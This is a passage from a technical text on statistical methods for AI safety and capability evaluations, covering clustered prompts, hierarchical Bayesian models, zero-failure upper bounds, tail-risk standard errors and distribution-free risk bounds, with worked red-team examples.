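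Shrinkage is reasonable if the small families are similar in kind to the large ones. It can mislead in a red-team test, where the evaluator wants to find weak spots like family E, whose two answers were both severe. How far the estimate moves depends on $d$. Setting $d$ to 0.5 raises the estimate for two failures in two answers from 28 to 82 percent.

A similar model with normal distributions can be used for severity scores. In the red-team data, the families differ so much that this model would lower family E's mean only from 9 to about 8.8. But five families give little information about how much families differ in general. Even if the family means come from a normal distribution, the data are compatible with a standard deviation from about 2 to 10.

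When clusters are few or failures are rare, evaluators often use a *Bayesian* analysis. They start from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the test, and use the data to update it to a *posterior*. A 95 percent *credible interval* contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. With few clusters, the prior can strongly influence the result.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

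An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for clustered questions by simulating test results from a beta-binomial model:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1,1),\quad d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1),\quad \theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)\big),\quad y_{i,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

In the simulation, the overall success rate $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the concentration $d$ averages 1. Each cluster $t$ has its own randomly drawn rate $\theta_t$, which is the probability that each answer $y_{i,t}$ is right. The researchers drew 100 values of $\theta$ and simulated 200 data sets for each at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. They calculated intervals with the ordinary and clustered standard errors, the bootstrap, the Wilson method and Bayesian models with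 and without clusters.

Only the Bayesian method with clusters reached its stated coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for such data, had lower coverage than stated in small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues used the same priors to simulate the data and to analyse them, which partly guarantees the Bayesian method's success. When the true values come from the prior, 95 percent credible intervals must have 95 percent coverage on average. The failure of the other methods is more informative, although the simulation is a hard test for them because its average intra-cluster correlation is about 0.6, higher than the 0.1 to 0.5 implied by Miller's measurements.

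The researchers therefore also simulated data that didn't match the prior. They drew $\theta$ from three narrower distributions, centred on 17, 50 and 83 percent, and then fixed it at 50, 80 and 95 percent. The Bayesian method with clusters still came close to its stated coverage, and the other methods still performed poorly in small samples. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the prior for $\theta$. However, the researchers don't describe a similar test of the prior for $d$, which determines how strongly answers in a cluster are correlated. The lowest failure rate they fixed was 5 percent, so they largely left out the rarer failures that matter in many safety tests.

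The comparison also left out t intervals on cluster means. Bowyer and colleagues did try a t interval for the difference between two models with independent questions. It had better coverage than the normal interval, but they dismissed it because in small samples it could be more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useless for choosing between models, but it shows that the test is too small.

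They agree that the normal approximation suffices when its assumptions hold, but point out that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough. They also consider the alternatives equally easy to use, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. This is convincing for independent pass-or-fail answers, where the Wilson interval takes one line of code. The argument is weaker for clustered answers because, although the Bayesian calculation takes a fraction of a second, the evaluator has to choose a prior for the correlation and defend it.

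### HiBayES

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, uses hierarchical models with several nested levels. In a typical model, the log-odds of success in each domain come from a normal distribution shared by all domains.

Luettgau and colleagues applied such a model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47 percent for coding (with an interval from 44 to 49) and 84 percent for reasoning (83 to 85). The model's estimate of overall performance was about halfway between them, while the ordinary mean of all the answers was much closer to the reasoning score. They say that the ordinary mean overestimates overall performance. But the ordinary mean weights every question equally, while the hierarchical model weights the domains about equally, so the two figures have different estimands.

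The prior has little effect on the two domain scores, because each rests on more than a thousand answers. It matters much more for the interval around overall performance, because that interval depends on how much domains vary and the data contain only two domains. Under this prior, two domains with success rates near 50 percent would differ by more than about eight points only one time in twenty. The actual difference was 37 points, so the interval for overall performance is probably too narrow if it is meant to apply to other domains. Luettgau and colleagues themselves recommend a *prior predictive check*, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior before looking at the data. That check would have exposed the problem.

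Another of their examples uses GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks. Each model attempted each task about ten times at a given setting, and on most tasks it either always passed or always failed. A beta-binomial model described these results better than an ordinary binomial model, according to a score that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. This supports using the beta-binomial model for repeated attempts at a task. It doesn't show that the method works with few clusters, because 165 is a fairly large number of clusters. The true answer isn't known in any of the examples, so they can't establish coverage either.

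The paper's rule for comparing two AI models is also risky with little data. Under this rule, the models are different if their intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. But a very small test produces a very wide interval, which will contain almost any other. A model with a severity interval from 0 to 7.4 would therefore count as equivalent to one with an interval from 2 to 3. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should instead decide how large a difference would matter and show that the interval for the difference between the models excludes differences that large.

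### Mixed models and averages over tasks

NIST uses generalised linear mixed models, which are hierarchical models for outcomes such as right or wrong answers. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a common normal distribution. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalised accuracy, the mixed models gave estimates similar to the ordinary averages but with narrower intervals. They also gave correct estimates with less uncertainty in simulations.

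NIST claims this extra precision only when the statistical model is well specified. Evaluators can check some of its assumptions by looking at the estimated question difficulties. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the difficulty for the AI models. A question that is unexpectedly hard for every AI model may have a wrong answer key, so this check can also find faults in the test. The check would be much less useful with five clusters, because five values are too few to judge the shape of a distribution.

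A benchmark that averages over tasks raises a similar issue. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared a bootstrap with a beta-binomial hierarchical model on VTAB, a set of 19 image-classification tasks. They didn't have answers to individual questions, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The two methods gave nearly identical results. The gap between the best two models was 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8 under the bootstrap and from −0.3 to 0.9 under the hierarchical model. This agreement is expected because every task has at least 711 test images and the prior was weak. The intervals describe accuracy only on these 19 tasks. The bootstrap redraws images within each task but not the tasks, so it leaves out uncertainty about how the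 models would do on new tasks.

Longjohn and colleagues also give an example in which the hierarchical model appears to do better. Models A and B each complete three tasks, which have 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both get exactly half the questions right on each of the two larger tasks. On the small task, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B's true success rate on the small task is 52.5 percent, and all the other true rates are 50 percent. The bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, so we can't tell from it which model is better. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points, which correctly indicates that B is better.

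But the prior already favoured B. For each task, it added the equivalent of about 4,000 answers per model, with success rates of 50 percent for A and 52.5 percent for B. If the priors were swapped between the models, the same data would favour A by about one point, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.9. The example therefore shows the danger of a strong prior better than its benefits. An evaluator who uses a strong prior should repeat the analysis with a different one and publish both results.

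### No failures in 300 prompts

Suppose a model passes all 300 prompts in a safety test. If the prompts are independent and the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 prompts the bound is 0.99 percent. The approximation $3/n$ is known as the *rule of three*.

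If the 300 prompts are instead 30 requests with ten near-copies of each, and the copies always pass or fail together, the evaluator has only 30 independent results. The bound rises to 9.5 percent, although the table still shows 300 passes.

Most tests lie between these extremes. The table gives the bound for 30 families of ten prompts at several intra-cluster correlations. The middle column uses the beta-binomial model, and the last column uses the formula for independent prompts with the effective sample size in place of the number of prompts.

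| Intra-cluster correlation | Upper bound, beta-binomial | Upper bound, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Using the effective sample size here gives bounds that are too high, because it comes from a formula for variances, not for the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur warns against using it this way and recommends publishing both a bound that assumes independent prompts and one from a model that accounts for the clusters.

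The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from this test, because 300 identical scores don't vary between or within families. The estimate has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the model that failed some of the same prompts. With the priors of Bowyer and colleagues, the upper bound would be about 6 percent, but this depends heavily on their prior for $d$. Without good evidence about the correlation, the safest choice is to count each family as one observation and report an upper bound of 9.5 percent.

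If the evaluator had never written family E and had counted only severities of 5 or more as failures, the red-team test would have found no failures in the remaining 18 answers. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 15 percent if those answers were independent, but it would rise to 53 percent if each of the four families counted as one observation.

### How much a clean result can prove

A test with no observed failures can still be strong evidence against a fairly high failure rate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 independent prompts. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the evaluator would need 2,995 prompts for the same assurance. Kaur uses such calculations to argue against both dismissing safety benchmarks as nearly worthless and treating every result without failures as proof of safety.

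To measure how strong the evidence is, Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. Seeing no failures on 520 independent prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, seeing no failures on even 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely at the lower rate. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence about very rare, catastrophic failures.

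Clustering weakens all these results. If the 520 prompts came in 52 families of ten with a within-family correlation of 0.1, a result with no failures would favour the 0.5 percent rate over the 1 percent rate by a factor of 6 instead of 14. If the prompts in each family were near-copies, the factor would be only 1.3. Kaur's sample sizes are therefore minimums, and a benchmark with that many prompts may still be too small if they are clustered.

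An attacker who adapts each attempt to the last one produces an even tighter cluster. Kaur treats the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it would almost always break an unsafe model and rarely break a safe one. In her example, a campaign has a 90 percent chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10 percent chance of breaking a safe one. If the campaign fails, that is as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure, when the failure rate per prompt is 0.1 percent for the unsafe model and 0.05 percent for the safe one. The 90 percent figure has to come from trying the same attack on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says developers almost never publish that rate.

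Sampling several answers per prompt creates another ambiguity. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.3 and 3.1 percent, if the prompts are independent. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, and the report doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the chance that a single answer is harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

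### Choosing an interval by the number of clusters

The cut-offs in the table are rough. They also assume that no single cluster contains a large share of the data.

| Clusters | Interval for a mean or failure rate | Use of a hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | t interval on the cluster means, published with the result for every cluster | Only with outside evidence about how much clusters differ |
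| 10 to 50 | t interval on the cluster means | Useful as a second analysis, with at least two priors |
| More than 50 | Clustered standard error with a multiplier of about 2 | Useful for estimates of individual clusters or extra precision |
| Any number, with no failures | Upper bounds that count prompts and families separately | Only with a correlation from another test |

A t interval on cluster means estimates the cluster-weighted mean. An evaluator who wants the question-weighted mean can use its clustered standard error, with the small-sample correction, and the same t multiplier. For the red-team data this gives 2.0 ± 2.9, which is shorter than the interval on cluster means, mainly because family E has less weight. When cluster sizes are very unequal, the question-weighted interval is less reliable than the one on cluster means.

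If only one or two clusters contain failures, the t interval for the failure rate is unreliable too. The evaluator can instead count a family as failed if any of its answers fails, and calculate a Wilson interval for the share of failed families. In the red-team test, one of the five families failed, and the interval runs from 4 to 62 percent. This share measures something slightly different from the failure rate, because a family with more rewordings has more chances to fail.

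Adding clusters helps more than using a better formula. If new requests vary as much as the five in the red-team test, the evaluator would need about 50 of them, with one wording each, to estimate mean severity to within one point.

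## Standard errors for quantiles, tail averages and expectiles

The clustered standard error of a mean is built from residuals. For other summaries, a score's *influence* takes the place of its residual. Influence is roughly the number of scores times the change in the summary when the evaluator adds one more copy of that score. The rest of the calculation stays the same:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g} I_i\Big)^2}.$$

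### The influence of one score

If an estimating equation defines the summary, the influence is the score's contribution to that equation, divided by the rate at which the average contribution falls as the summary rises. For the mean, the expectile and CVaR this gives

$$I^{\text{mean}}_i=x_i-\bar x,\qquad I^{\text{expectile}}_i=\frac{w_i\,(x_i-e_t)}{\bar w},\qquad I^{\text{CVaR}}_i=q+\frac{\max(x_i-q,\,0)}{1-\alpha}-\text{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

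Here $w_i$ is $t$ for scores above the expectile and $1-t$ for the others, $\bar w$ is the average of these weights, and $q$ is the quantile where the tail begins. For the red-team data at level 0.9, $\bar w$ is 0.18. The score of 10 has an influence of 8 on the mean, 24 on the expectile and 55 on CVaR. Every score of 4 or less has an influence of −5 on CVaR.

| Sum of influences | Mean | 0.9 expectile | CVaR, worst tenth |
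|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | −12 | −20.5 | −40 |
| Family B | −4 | −9.1 | −20 |
| Family C | 0 | −6.9 | −20 |
| Family D | 2 | −2.3 | −10 |
| Family E | 14 | 38.9 | 90 |
| **Estimate** | **2.0** | **5.11** | **9** |
| **Clustered standard error** | **0.95** | **2.27** | **5.15** |
| Standard error ignoring families | 0.57 | 1.50 | 3.43 |

Ignoring the families makes all three standard errors too small by about a third or more. The clustered standard errors also increase quickly as the summary puts more weight on the tail. If new families varied as much as these five, getting the standard error below one point would take about 5 families for the mean, 26 for the expectile and 133 for CVaR.

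To compare two models on the same prompts, the evaluator subtracts one model's influence from the other's on each prompt before adding within families. In the earlier comparison, one model always scores 2.5, so its influence is zero on every prompt for all of these summaries, and the standard error of the difference is the other model's standard error. The constant model is 0.5 points worse on the mean, 2.6 better on the expectile and 6.5 better on CVaR. All three differences are less than 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the reversal in ranking could be due to chance in which five requests the evaluator wrote.

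The standard error for CVaR also depends on the choice of $q$. In the red-team data, any number in the gap from 4 to 8 could serve as $q$. CVaR is 9 for all of them, but its standard error falls from 5.15 with $q=4$ to 1.03 with $q=8$. The formula assumes that the quantile has only one possible value, which is reasonable for thousands of finely graded scores but not for 20 whole numbers with a gap in the middle.

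### Why the quantile needs a density

A score's contribution to the quantile's estimating equation depends only on which side of the quantile it falls. Its influence is

$$I^{\text{quantile}}_i=\frac{\alpha-\mathbf 1\{x_i\le q\}}{f(q)},$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of scores at the quantile, meaning the share of scores per point of severity in its immediate neighbourhood. If scores are sparse there, a small change in the share below $q$ moves the quantile a long way.

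The numerator is easy to calculate. In the red-team data, it is 10 percentage points, the clustered standard error of the share of scores at or below 4. To estimate the density, the evaluator has to choose the width of a window around 4 and count the scores inside it. A window of half a point to either side gives a standard error of 2.1 for the quantile, and a window of three points to either side gives 0.95. As the economist Andreas Hagemann points out in the paper discussed below, two researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data by choosing different windows.

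An evaluator can avoid estimating the density by putting an interval around the share and reading off the quantiles at its ends. An interval of two standard errors on either side of 90 percent runs from 69 percent to more than 100 percent. The quantile at level 0.69 is 2, so the interval for the 0.9 quantile runs from 2 to the top of the scale. The cluster bootstrap also avoids estimating the density, and it works for every summary in this section.

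### What the cluster bootstrap does with one severe family

There are only 3,125 ordered ways to draw five families with replacement, so the bootstrap distribution for the red-team data can be computed exactly, without simulation. Across all 3,125 draws, the standard error is 3.1 for the 0.9 quantile and 2.9 for CVaR. The middle 95 percent of the CVaR values runs from 2.4 to 10.

A standard error describes these distributions poorly, because the estimates depend mostly on whether the sample contains family E. CVaR averages 3.3 and never exceeds 4 in the 33 percent of samples without family E, and averages 9.2 and never falls below 5.7 in the rest. The bootstrapped quantile is 4 or less in 56 percent of the samples, 8 in 24 percent and 10 in 19 percent, and never falls between 4 and 8.

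No resampling method can account for a severe family that the evaluator never wrote. If the evaluator had left out family E, the remaining 18 scores would have a CVaR of 3.6 with a clustered standard error of 0.6, which would look like a fairly precise measurement of a model whose worst answers are mild.

Adding families to the test helps only if several of them have scores in the tail. If a single family in a large test holds all the severe answers, about 37 percent of bootstrap samples will omit it, and adding harmless families barely changes this. With three severe families, about 5 percent of samples omit all of them, and with five, fewer than 1 percent do. An evaluator who reports a tail average should therefore state how many families contributed to it.

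### A bootstrap for quantile regression

*Quantile regression* predicts a quantile from other information, such as the topic of a request or the version of the model. An evaluator might use it to check whether a new version has a lower 0.9 quantile after accounting for topic and language. *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2015) develops a bootstrap for quantile regression on clustered data that needs no density estimate and keeps every cluster in every repetition.

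The method, which he calls the wild gradient bootstrap, disturbs the estimating equation instead of redrawing the data:

1. Fit the quantile regression and add up each cluster's contributions to the estimating equation.
2. Multiply each cluster's sum by its own random number, drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and add the results.
3. Find the coefficients that make the estimating equation equal to this random total instead of zero.
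4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the coefficients.

For a plain quantile, this is equivalent to taking the quantile at a randomly shifted level. If the random total for the red-team data is 1, then 17 scores instead of 18 are at or below the new quantile, so the level is 0.85 and the quantile is 3. All scores in a cluster share one random number, so the shifts in level preserve the dependence among them.

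Hagemann tested the method on simulated clusters of 5 to 15 observations with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5. The true coefficient at the median was zero, so a test at the 5 percent level should have rejected zero 5 percent of the time. With cut-offs from the bootstrap distribution, the test rejected it 9.8 percent of the time with 10 clusters, 6.8 percent with 20 and 5.4 percent with 100. Tests that used a density estimate and a clustered formula rejected too often, and those that did not account for clustering did much worse.

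The test worked less well when it used the bootstrap only for the standard error and took its cut-off from the normal distribution. With 10 clusters, false rejections rose to 11.4 percent, and the test found a real effect at the 0.75 quantile in only 1.9 percent of the simulations, compared with 15.5 percent for the bootstrap cut-offs. With 75 clusters, when the bootstrap drew its random numbers from either of two symmetric distributions, tests using these standard errors lost much of their power to detect effects at quantile levels near 0.1 and 0.9. This did not happen with a skewed distribution. An evaluator interested in a high quantile should therefore use the skewed version, which Hagemann recommends in general.

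These results are encouraging for tests with 20 or more clusters, but the false-rejection rates are for the median, which is easier to estimate than a 0.9 quantile. The theory also assumes many small clusters and scores with a smooth density. Whole-number severity grades have no density, and the method may work less well when many grades are tied at the quantile.

### Expectiles and working correlations

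The standard error of an expectile doesn't require a density estimate, because the expectile's estimating equation changes gradually as scores move. *Weighted asymmetric least squares regression for longitudinal data using GEE* (Barry, Oualkacha and Charpentier, 2018) proves that a clustered variance estimate computed from expectile influences becomes accurate as the number of clusters grows, if cluster sizes stay bounded. The result covers regressions as well as plain expectiles.

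They also added a *working correlation*, a guess about how scores in the same cluster are related. It can assume that all pairs are equally correlated, which suits paraphrases of one request, or that the correlation fades with distance, which suits successive turns of a conversation. It can also allow a separate correlation for each pair of positions. The method, called generalised expectile estimating equations, alternates between estimating the correlation from the current weighted residuals and re-estimating the coefficients with weights that account for it. A good guess makes the coefficients more precise. The clustered variance remains valid even when a bad guess reduces precision, because it uses the products of residuals observed within each cluster.

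The guessed correlation can still change the estimand. When clusters differ in size, an equal-correlation guess changes how much each cluster counts, as mixed models do. For the red-team data, a guess of 0.5 moves the 0.9 expectile from 5.11 to 6.43, most of the way to the cluster-weighted value of 6.73. With clusters of equal size, the same guess would leave a plain expectile unchanged, so it would add no precision. Working correlations are more useful for effects that vary within clusters, such as the difference between two models that answered the same prompts.

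Barry and colleagues ran 400 simulations per setting, each with 50 or 100 people and about four measurements per person, at expectile levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The estimates had almost no bias, and the calculated standard errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates. This supports the influence recipe for tests with at least 50 clusters, although the simulations did not include levels as extreme as 0.9.

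Their results on precision are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. When the errors were normally distributed with a constant spread, allowing a separate correlation for each pair was up to 3.8 times as efficient as assuming independence. According to the text, the gains grow with the correlation, but in the table they grow with the expectile level and hardly change with the correlation. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the gains should be equal at levels 0.25 and 0.75, and the table probably has the labels for correlation and expectile level swapped.

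The fading correlation also gained strangely little in this setting, at most a factor of 1.4. The simulated errors had exactly that structure, so it should have done about as well as the most flexible guess. When the spread of the errors varied, it gained more, but erratically. At level 0.25 the factors ranged from 1.5 to 3.5, apart from one of 17.9. An evaluator should be cautious about expecting gains of any particular size, and can assume independence when fitting and let the clustered variance account for the dependence.

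### A few very large clusters

Even with hundreds of clusters, the normal approximation can fail if a few clusters are very large. A sufficient condition for the approximation is that the square of the largest cluster's size is small compared with the total number of scores.

Suppose a test has 10,000 scores, most of them unrelated, but 300 come from one template and rise and fall together. If each score has variance 1, the sum of those 300 has a variance of about 90,000, while the sum of the other 9,700 has a variance of about 9,700. So 3 percent of the scores account for about 90 percent of the variance in the total. The mean may still be close to the right value, but its error mostly reflects a single draw, so averaging does little to make that error normally distributed.

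Yomakou and colleagues simulated this problem with 600 clusters and applied a treatment to every fifth one. Their formula for cluster sizes gives the largest cluster 1,200 of about 5,400 observations. Observations within a cluster had a correlation of 0.96, about as strong as in the red-team data. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level rejected the true treatment effect.

| | Clustered formula | Cluster bootstrap | Averages within clusters, with bootstrap |
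|---|---|---|---|
| Median regression | 91.0% | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| Mean regression (expectile at level 0.5) | 62.7% | 24.7% | 6.0% |

In the median regression, the clustered formula gave an average standard error of 0.12, but the typical error was 1.08. The formula's standard error was probably too small in part because the estimate follows the largest cluster, which leaves that cluster with small residuals. Increasing the number of clusters from 150 to 600 reduced the typical error only from 1.11 to 1.08, because the largest cluster grew as well.

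Yomakou and colleagues study a remedy that averages the contributions to the estimating equation within each cluster and treats each average as one observation, so every cluster gets equal weight. The typical error in the median regression fell from 0.26 to 0.13 over the same range. Most of the improvement comes from the averaging rather than the bootstrap, since averaging with an ordinary formula gave rejection rates of 7.3 and 5.7 percent.

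They also built confidence bands for the treatment's effect on the whole curve of quantiles or expectiles from level 0.1 to 0.9. With 600 clusters, the usual bands missed some part of the true quantile curve in 15.2 percent of the simulations and some part of the expectile curve in 18.6 percent. With averaging, the rates were 4.1 and 7.0 percent. When they made the cluster sizes much less unequal, with a largest cluster of 18, the usual methods worked about as well as averaging.

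The simulation gives every cluster the same true effect, so averaging leaves the estimand unchanged. In most AI evaluations, averaging would change the estimand to the cluster-weighted one. For the red-team data, averaging gives an expectile of 6.73 with a standard error of 1.76. An evaluator who needs the question-weighted figure, perhaps because one template accounts for a fifth of user traffic, cannot solve the problem by averaging. It would be better to report that template separately and collect unrelated prompts for the rest.

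### Bounds that hold for any distribution

An upper bound is often more useful than a standard error for a safety claim. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds on quantiles and CVaR that don't require a normal approximation or a density.

The simplest version uses one of the sorted scores as a bound on a quantile. The highest of $n$ independent scores falls below the population's 0.9 quantile with probability at most $0.9^n$. This is 4.7 percent for 29 scores, so their maximum is a 95 percent upper bound on that quantile. With more data, the bound can be a lower-ranked score, such as the 22nd highest of 300 independent scores.

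For CVaR, Snell and colleagues use all the sorted scores. They calculate how small the population's share at or below each score could plausibly be, which gives an upper bound on every quantile. Averaging these bounds over the worst tenth gives a bound on CVaR. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, an evaluator can decide afterwards which level or tail average to report.

The CVaR bound needs a known maximum score, since the sample contains no information about severities above the highest one observed. A scale from 0 to 10 has one, but money lost may not. Even with a maximum, small samples give weak bounds. If 30 independent answers all score 0, as many as 9.5 percent of the population's answers could still score 10, so any valid 95 percent bound on the CVaR of the worst tenth must be at least 9.5. With 300 independent zeros, the bound could be as low as 1.

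In an image-recognition test with losses between 0 and 1, the best method guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.42, and the actual value was 0.21. The guarantee for a single quantile was much closer, at 0.17 against an actual 0.13. Part of the gap came from correcting for the choice among many settings of the same program. Each additional setting makes it more likely that one looks good by chance, so Snell and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of settings.

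*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies the same bounds to the instructions that a developer adds to every user's request. In its example, an organisation has 25 candidate instructions and wants 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of answers will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The procedure keeps only the candidates whose upper bound meets this limit, from which the organisation can choose the most helpful. It also divides the error rate by 25, so the organisation needs at least 80 independent test requests, compared with 39 for a single candidate. With exactly 80, a candidate passes only if every answer scores below the limit.

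### One answer from each family

Both papers assume that the test data are independent draws from the population the model will face. Paraphrases violate this assumption, and the guarantee can fail badly. If the 300 prompts are again 30 requests with ten identically scored near-copies of each, the 22nd highest score belongs to the third-worst request. With finely graded scores, that score falls below the population's 0.9 quantile 41 percent of the time, not the 5 percent the evaluator expects.

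Drawing one answer at random from each family gives independent scores if the families are independent draws from a wider population of requests. The evaluator then has 30 scores instead of 300, and the upper bound on the 0.9 quantile is the highest of them. The method gives no useful bound for the red-team data, because the highest of five scores has a 59 percent chance of falling below the 0.9 quantile. The only safe bound there is 10, the top of the scale.

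The restored guarantee applies to the cluster-weighted population, because every family supplies one answer regardless of its size. If large families tend to be more severe, the bound can be too low for the question-weighted population. To get a guarantee for that population, the evaluator would have to start by drawing unrelated prompts from the full pool. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who searches for the worst request, because the attacker's prompts are not a random draw from either population.

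The result also depends on which answer the evaluator draws from each family. The evaluator can repeat the draw many times, compute a 97.5 percent bound each time, and publish the median of these bounds, but publishing the lowest would be invalid. Each bound has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least half of them are too low is at most 5 percent. The median is therefore a valid 95 percent bound. It uses more of the data than a single draw does, although it still depends on only 30 independent families.

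## Similar prompts, repeated answers and several model versions

The methods described so far assume that every score belongs to only one cluster and that the evaluator knows which one. But attack prompts often come in a list that doesn't show which ones are variants of the same idea. And when several versions of a model answer the same prompts, each score belongs to both a prompt family and a model version.

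### Finding clusters from the wording

Llewellyn and colleagues group unlabelled prompts by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings:

1. Draw a possible number of clusters from a prior distribution.
2. Merge the most similar prompts until that number of clusters remains.
3. Give each cluster a single success rate, shared by all its prompts, and estimate it from the observed successes.
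4. Average the rates over the clusters.
5. Repeat thousands of times, giving more weight to the numbers of clusters that explain the successes well.

The wording of the prompts therefore decides which of them belong together, and the scores influence only how many clusters there are.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. One set tries to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal, and another asks it to repeat a word forever. Pythia and Mamba, two models with 2.8 billion parameters each, answered every prompt 25 times. The range given earlier for how much the number of independent prompts is overstated, 1.3 to 5.6, comes from these tests. The method's mean absolute error in predicting results for held-out prompts was 4 to 73 percent lower than that of methods that ignore clusters.

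That reduction is less impressive than it looks because the researchers split each hand-labelled cluster between the training and test data, so a held-out prompt usually had near-copies among the prompts used for fitting. The result shows that a prompt's neighbours help to predict its success rate, but not that the method would predict how often an unfamiliar attack succeeds or that its estimate of the overall success rate is more accurate.

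The number of clusters also depends partly on the prior. The paper describes the prior as relatively diffuse, but for 64 prompts it puts 95 percent of the probability between 22 and 44 clusters. The prior alone therefore implies an overstatement by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. However, the researchers report that other diffuse priors gave similar results.

The table shows the estimated success rates of the terminal-code attacks, with 95 percent intervals.

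| Method | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over prompts | 31% (22 to 40) | 21% (13 to 28) |
| Average over learned clusters | 26% (24 to 28) | 24% (24 to 24) |
| Average over hand-labelled clusters | 20% (20 to 20) | 23% (23 to 24) |

Mamba looks much more vulnerable than Pythia on the plain average, slightly more vulnerable with learned clusters and slightly less vulnerable with hand-labelled ones. The estimates moved mainly because the method gives every cluster equal weight, whatever its size. The paper presents such changes as corrections for dependence between prompts, but dependence makes an average less precise without biasing it. Weighting clusters equally is a reasonable choice for attack prompts, but it changes the estimand, and an evaluator could do it simply by averaging the cluster means.

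The method's intervals are also surprisingly narrow. For all four attack sets and both models, they are narrower than intervals that treat the prompts as independent. If the test contains fewer independent prompts than it seems to, an interval for attacks of this kind in general should be wider. The method allows for randomness in the answers and for an unknown number of clusters, but not for the possibility that another author would have written different attacks, so its intervals appear to describe only the clusters in the test. In the red-team data, the cluster-weighted mean has a standard error of about 0.3 if the five families are fixed and 1.37 if another test would use new ones. An evaluator who wants to generalise can calculate a t interval from the means of the learned clusters.

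Similar wording is an imperfect guide to whether prompts test the same weakness. Requests to kill a Python process and to kill a python look alike but test different things. Conversely, the same trick, such as asking for a scene in a novel, may work for both lock-picking and poisons, though the two prompts share few words. It makes sense for a person to read the clusters and for the evaluator to check whether a coarser or finer grouping changes the conclusion.

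### Labels at the wrong level

Items that share a label, such as a template or code repository, can be strongly or only weakly correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found an intra-cluster correlation of 0.74 for problems from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns each of its arithmetic templates into many problems. The correlation was only about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GSM-Symbolic, a score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from ten.

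The 250 templates are related because they derive from 100 original questions. Qiu estimated the correlation on one set of templates and checked the resulting predictions on another, then found that most of the original questions behind the first set had also produced templates in the second. Separating the data by original question hardly changed the correlation for single attempts. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28, though part of the fall may have come from having fewer distinct questions to estimate it from. When clusters are nested like this, the broader cluster is the safer unit.

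Labels can also suggest clustering that doesn't matter. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, grouping by subject and difficulty gave a correlation of 0.40. But when every simulated test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99 percent of the time. Subject and difficulty explain much of the variation in scores, but they add no sampling error if a repeat test would have the same mix.

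Having few clusters is a problem even when the cluster labels are good. A bootstrap that resampled whole clusters gave 95 percent intervals that contained the true score 85 percent of the time with ten templates, 53 percent with two repositories and never with one repository. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within clusters from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and used it to widen the ordinary interval. In the same three cases, the widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 95 percent of the time.

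### How many answers to collect per prompt

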